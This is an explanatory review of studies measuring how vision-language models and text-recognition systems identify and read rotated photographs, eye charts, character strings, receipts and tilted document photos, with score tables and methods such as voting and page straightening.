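Reading upside-down text may be easier if the reader first notices that it is upside down. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested whether VLMs can identify how a photograph has been rotated. They turned each photograph anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked the models which rotation they had applied. The table gives results for a set of 50 photographs.

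| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-4o with a vote | 86% | 88% | 80% | 86% |

The models usually recognised when pictures were upright, and most of the stronger ones recognised when they were upside down, but they could not tell which way a sideways picture had been turned. GPT-5's scores at 90° and 270° add up to 100%, as would be expected if it detected that a picture was sideways and guessed the direction. In a separate test of 300 pictures turned clockwise and 300 turned counter-clockwise, GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" 507 times.

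The human scores come from three people and are slightly inflated, because the researchers discarded any photograph that at least two of the three got wrong. This inflation can't explain differences of 40 points or more.

In the voting method, a program turns the picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks the model for the rotation of each copy, and subtracts the added rotation from each answer. One copy is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o usually gets both right. If it answers "90°" for both sideways copies, one of those answers is also correct, giving three correct votes out of four. The method requires four calls to the model and works only if the possible angles are known in advance. Fine-tuning was less successful. After Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs, it recognised about 80% of the upside-down pictures, but whenever it improved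 at 90° it got worse at 270°, and vice versa.

A test with printed letters produced similar one-sided errors. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave four companies' chat applications eye charts of 61 Es, the kind on which a patient says which way each E points. In the default mode, GPT scored 97.0%, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. The expected score from guessing was 25%. Letting the models reason for longer raised Grok's score to 96.6% and Gemini's to 64.4%, but lowered GPT's to 93.3%.

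In default mode, Claude read every E correctly on the chart where they all pointed down but none on the chart where they all pointed up, usually reporting those as pointing down. With the same prompt, Claude had scored 98.6% in an earlier test through Anthropic's API, compared with about 72% in the chat application, and nearly all of the difference came from the upward Es. The API and the chat application prepare images differently and may use different versions of the model. Wasif and colleagues did not record the exact versions in every session, so their results show how much scores can vary between products but are weak evidence about any particular model.

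### Predicting the result of a half turn

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, asked nine small open models how a string of characters in a picture would read after a 180° rotation. They used 342 strings of one to five characters, made only from b, d, p, q, 6 and 9. The rotation turns each of these characters into another of the six and reverses their order, so "bp6" becomes "9dq".

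Most of the models could read both the original string and the rotated one when shown it, but they could hardly ever predict one from the other. Qwen3.5-VL-9B read 96% of the strings in either orientation but predicted only 2%. MiniCPM-V-4.5 predicted the most, at 6%.

With the characters used, a "rotated" string looks like ordinary upright text, so the high reading scores do not show that the models can read upside-down writing. The low prediction scores are not purely a visual failure, because when Wang and colleagues gave six of the models the strings as typed text instead of pictures, none predicted more than 3.3% of them correctly. Explaining the rule in the prompt (reverse the order and turn each character) didn't help. In Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the last layers tended to favour the original string over the turned one, so the model often repeated the original or changed only part of it.

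Wang and colleagues also used 68 drawings and symbols whose meaning changes when they are upside down. The models predicted between 9% and 26% of the new meanings. When picking the turned picture from four options, they scored between 18% and 26%, no better than guessing. The researchers did not test people or larger models. People might find the strings hard, since readers confuse the letters b, d, p and q most on transformed pages.

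### Reading rotated text

The most direct way to test reading is to turn a page and compare the model's transcription with the correct text. Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Straight*, did this with 347 scanned receipts. They measured how many of four fields on each receipt a system extracted correctly, first with every receipt upright and then with the receipts divided evenly among 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The last column of the table removes the quarter of the second set that was still upright, assuming the systems read it as well as upright receipts in general.

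| System | All upright | Four orientations | Turned receipts only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.7% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6% | 68.2% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 46.6% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 29.1% | 27% |
| Tesseract | 49.1% | 24.1% | 16% |
| docTR | 64.5% | 15.6% | About 0% |

docTR, a conventional text-recognition program like Tesseract, seems to have read almost nothing on the turned receipts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash read them about as well as upright ones. But when Goswami and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of 12 angles a scanned form was turned to, it was right only 22% of the time. The two tests used different documents, but the results are good evidence that a model can read turned text without being able to identify the angle.

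The models made more errors at angles between the quarter turns. The researchers turned each of 50 forms to one of 12 angles, 30° apart, and measured the share of characters that had to be inserted, deleted or changed to correct the transcription. That share rose from 12% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 17% to 51% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 38% to 73% for GPT-4o. They tested only about four forms at each angle, too few to show at which angle reading starts to fail.

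Straightening the page first removed most of the loss in accuracy. Goswami and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the 12 angles, and it was right for 98% of the forms. After a program turned the forms upright, the error was 19% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 18% for Qwen2.5-VL and 38% for GPT-4o. The network can output only multiples of 30°, so this method could not correct a tilt of 10°.

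Some newer models have also been tested on photographs taken at an angle. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed 1,355 pages, scanned them, and photographed them with phones under various conditions. In one condition, which they call "skew", they tilted the camera. This makes parallel lines converge, which is a perspective distortion rather than the sideways slant of handwriting. The scores combine text, table and formula accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100.

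| System | Scanned | Camera tilted |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 75.0 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 38.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro lost no points and Kimi K2.5 lost less than one. GPT-5.2 lost nine, though some of this may come from using a camera instead of a scanner, since the model scored 80.9 on photographs taken in difficult lighting. PP-StructureV3, which splits the work among several programs, lost more than half its score. Cui and most of his colleagues work at Baidu, which makes PaddleOCR, so the top score deserves some caution. The benchmark is a weak test of large rotations, because the researchers corrected any photographs that were accidentally sideways or upside down.

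There appears to be no comparable published test of VLMs transcribing whole lines or pages of deliberately rotated, slanted or resized handwriting, and no published SERGE results for models released since GPT-5.2. The evidence from receipts and forms may not apply to handwriting, because handwritten letters are more ambiguous even when upright.

Specialised handwriting systems can handle large rotations with little loss of accuracy. *Rotation-free Online Handwritten Character Recognition Using Linear Recurrent Units* (2026) describes a program that recognised 94.6% of unrotated characters, 93.5% of those turned by up to 45° and 93.3% of those turned by any angle. Its remaining errors include mistaking a rotated U for a V. Unlike a VLM, which receives only the finished image, this program receives the path of the pen, including the order and direction of the strokes.

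For scanned pages, a simpler precaution is to correct the tilt before recognition. *Urdu Katib Handwritten Dataset* (2026) describes a program that turns each page to ten angles between −5° and 5° and adds up the ink in every row of pixels. It keeps the angle with the highest median total, which is usually the one where the lines of writing are level. This corrects a page that was scanned slightly crooked, but not one scanned sideways, and it leaves the slant of individual letters unchanged.
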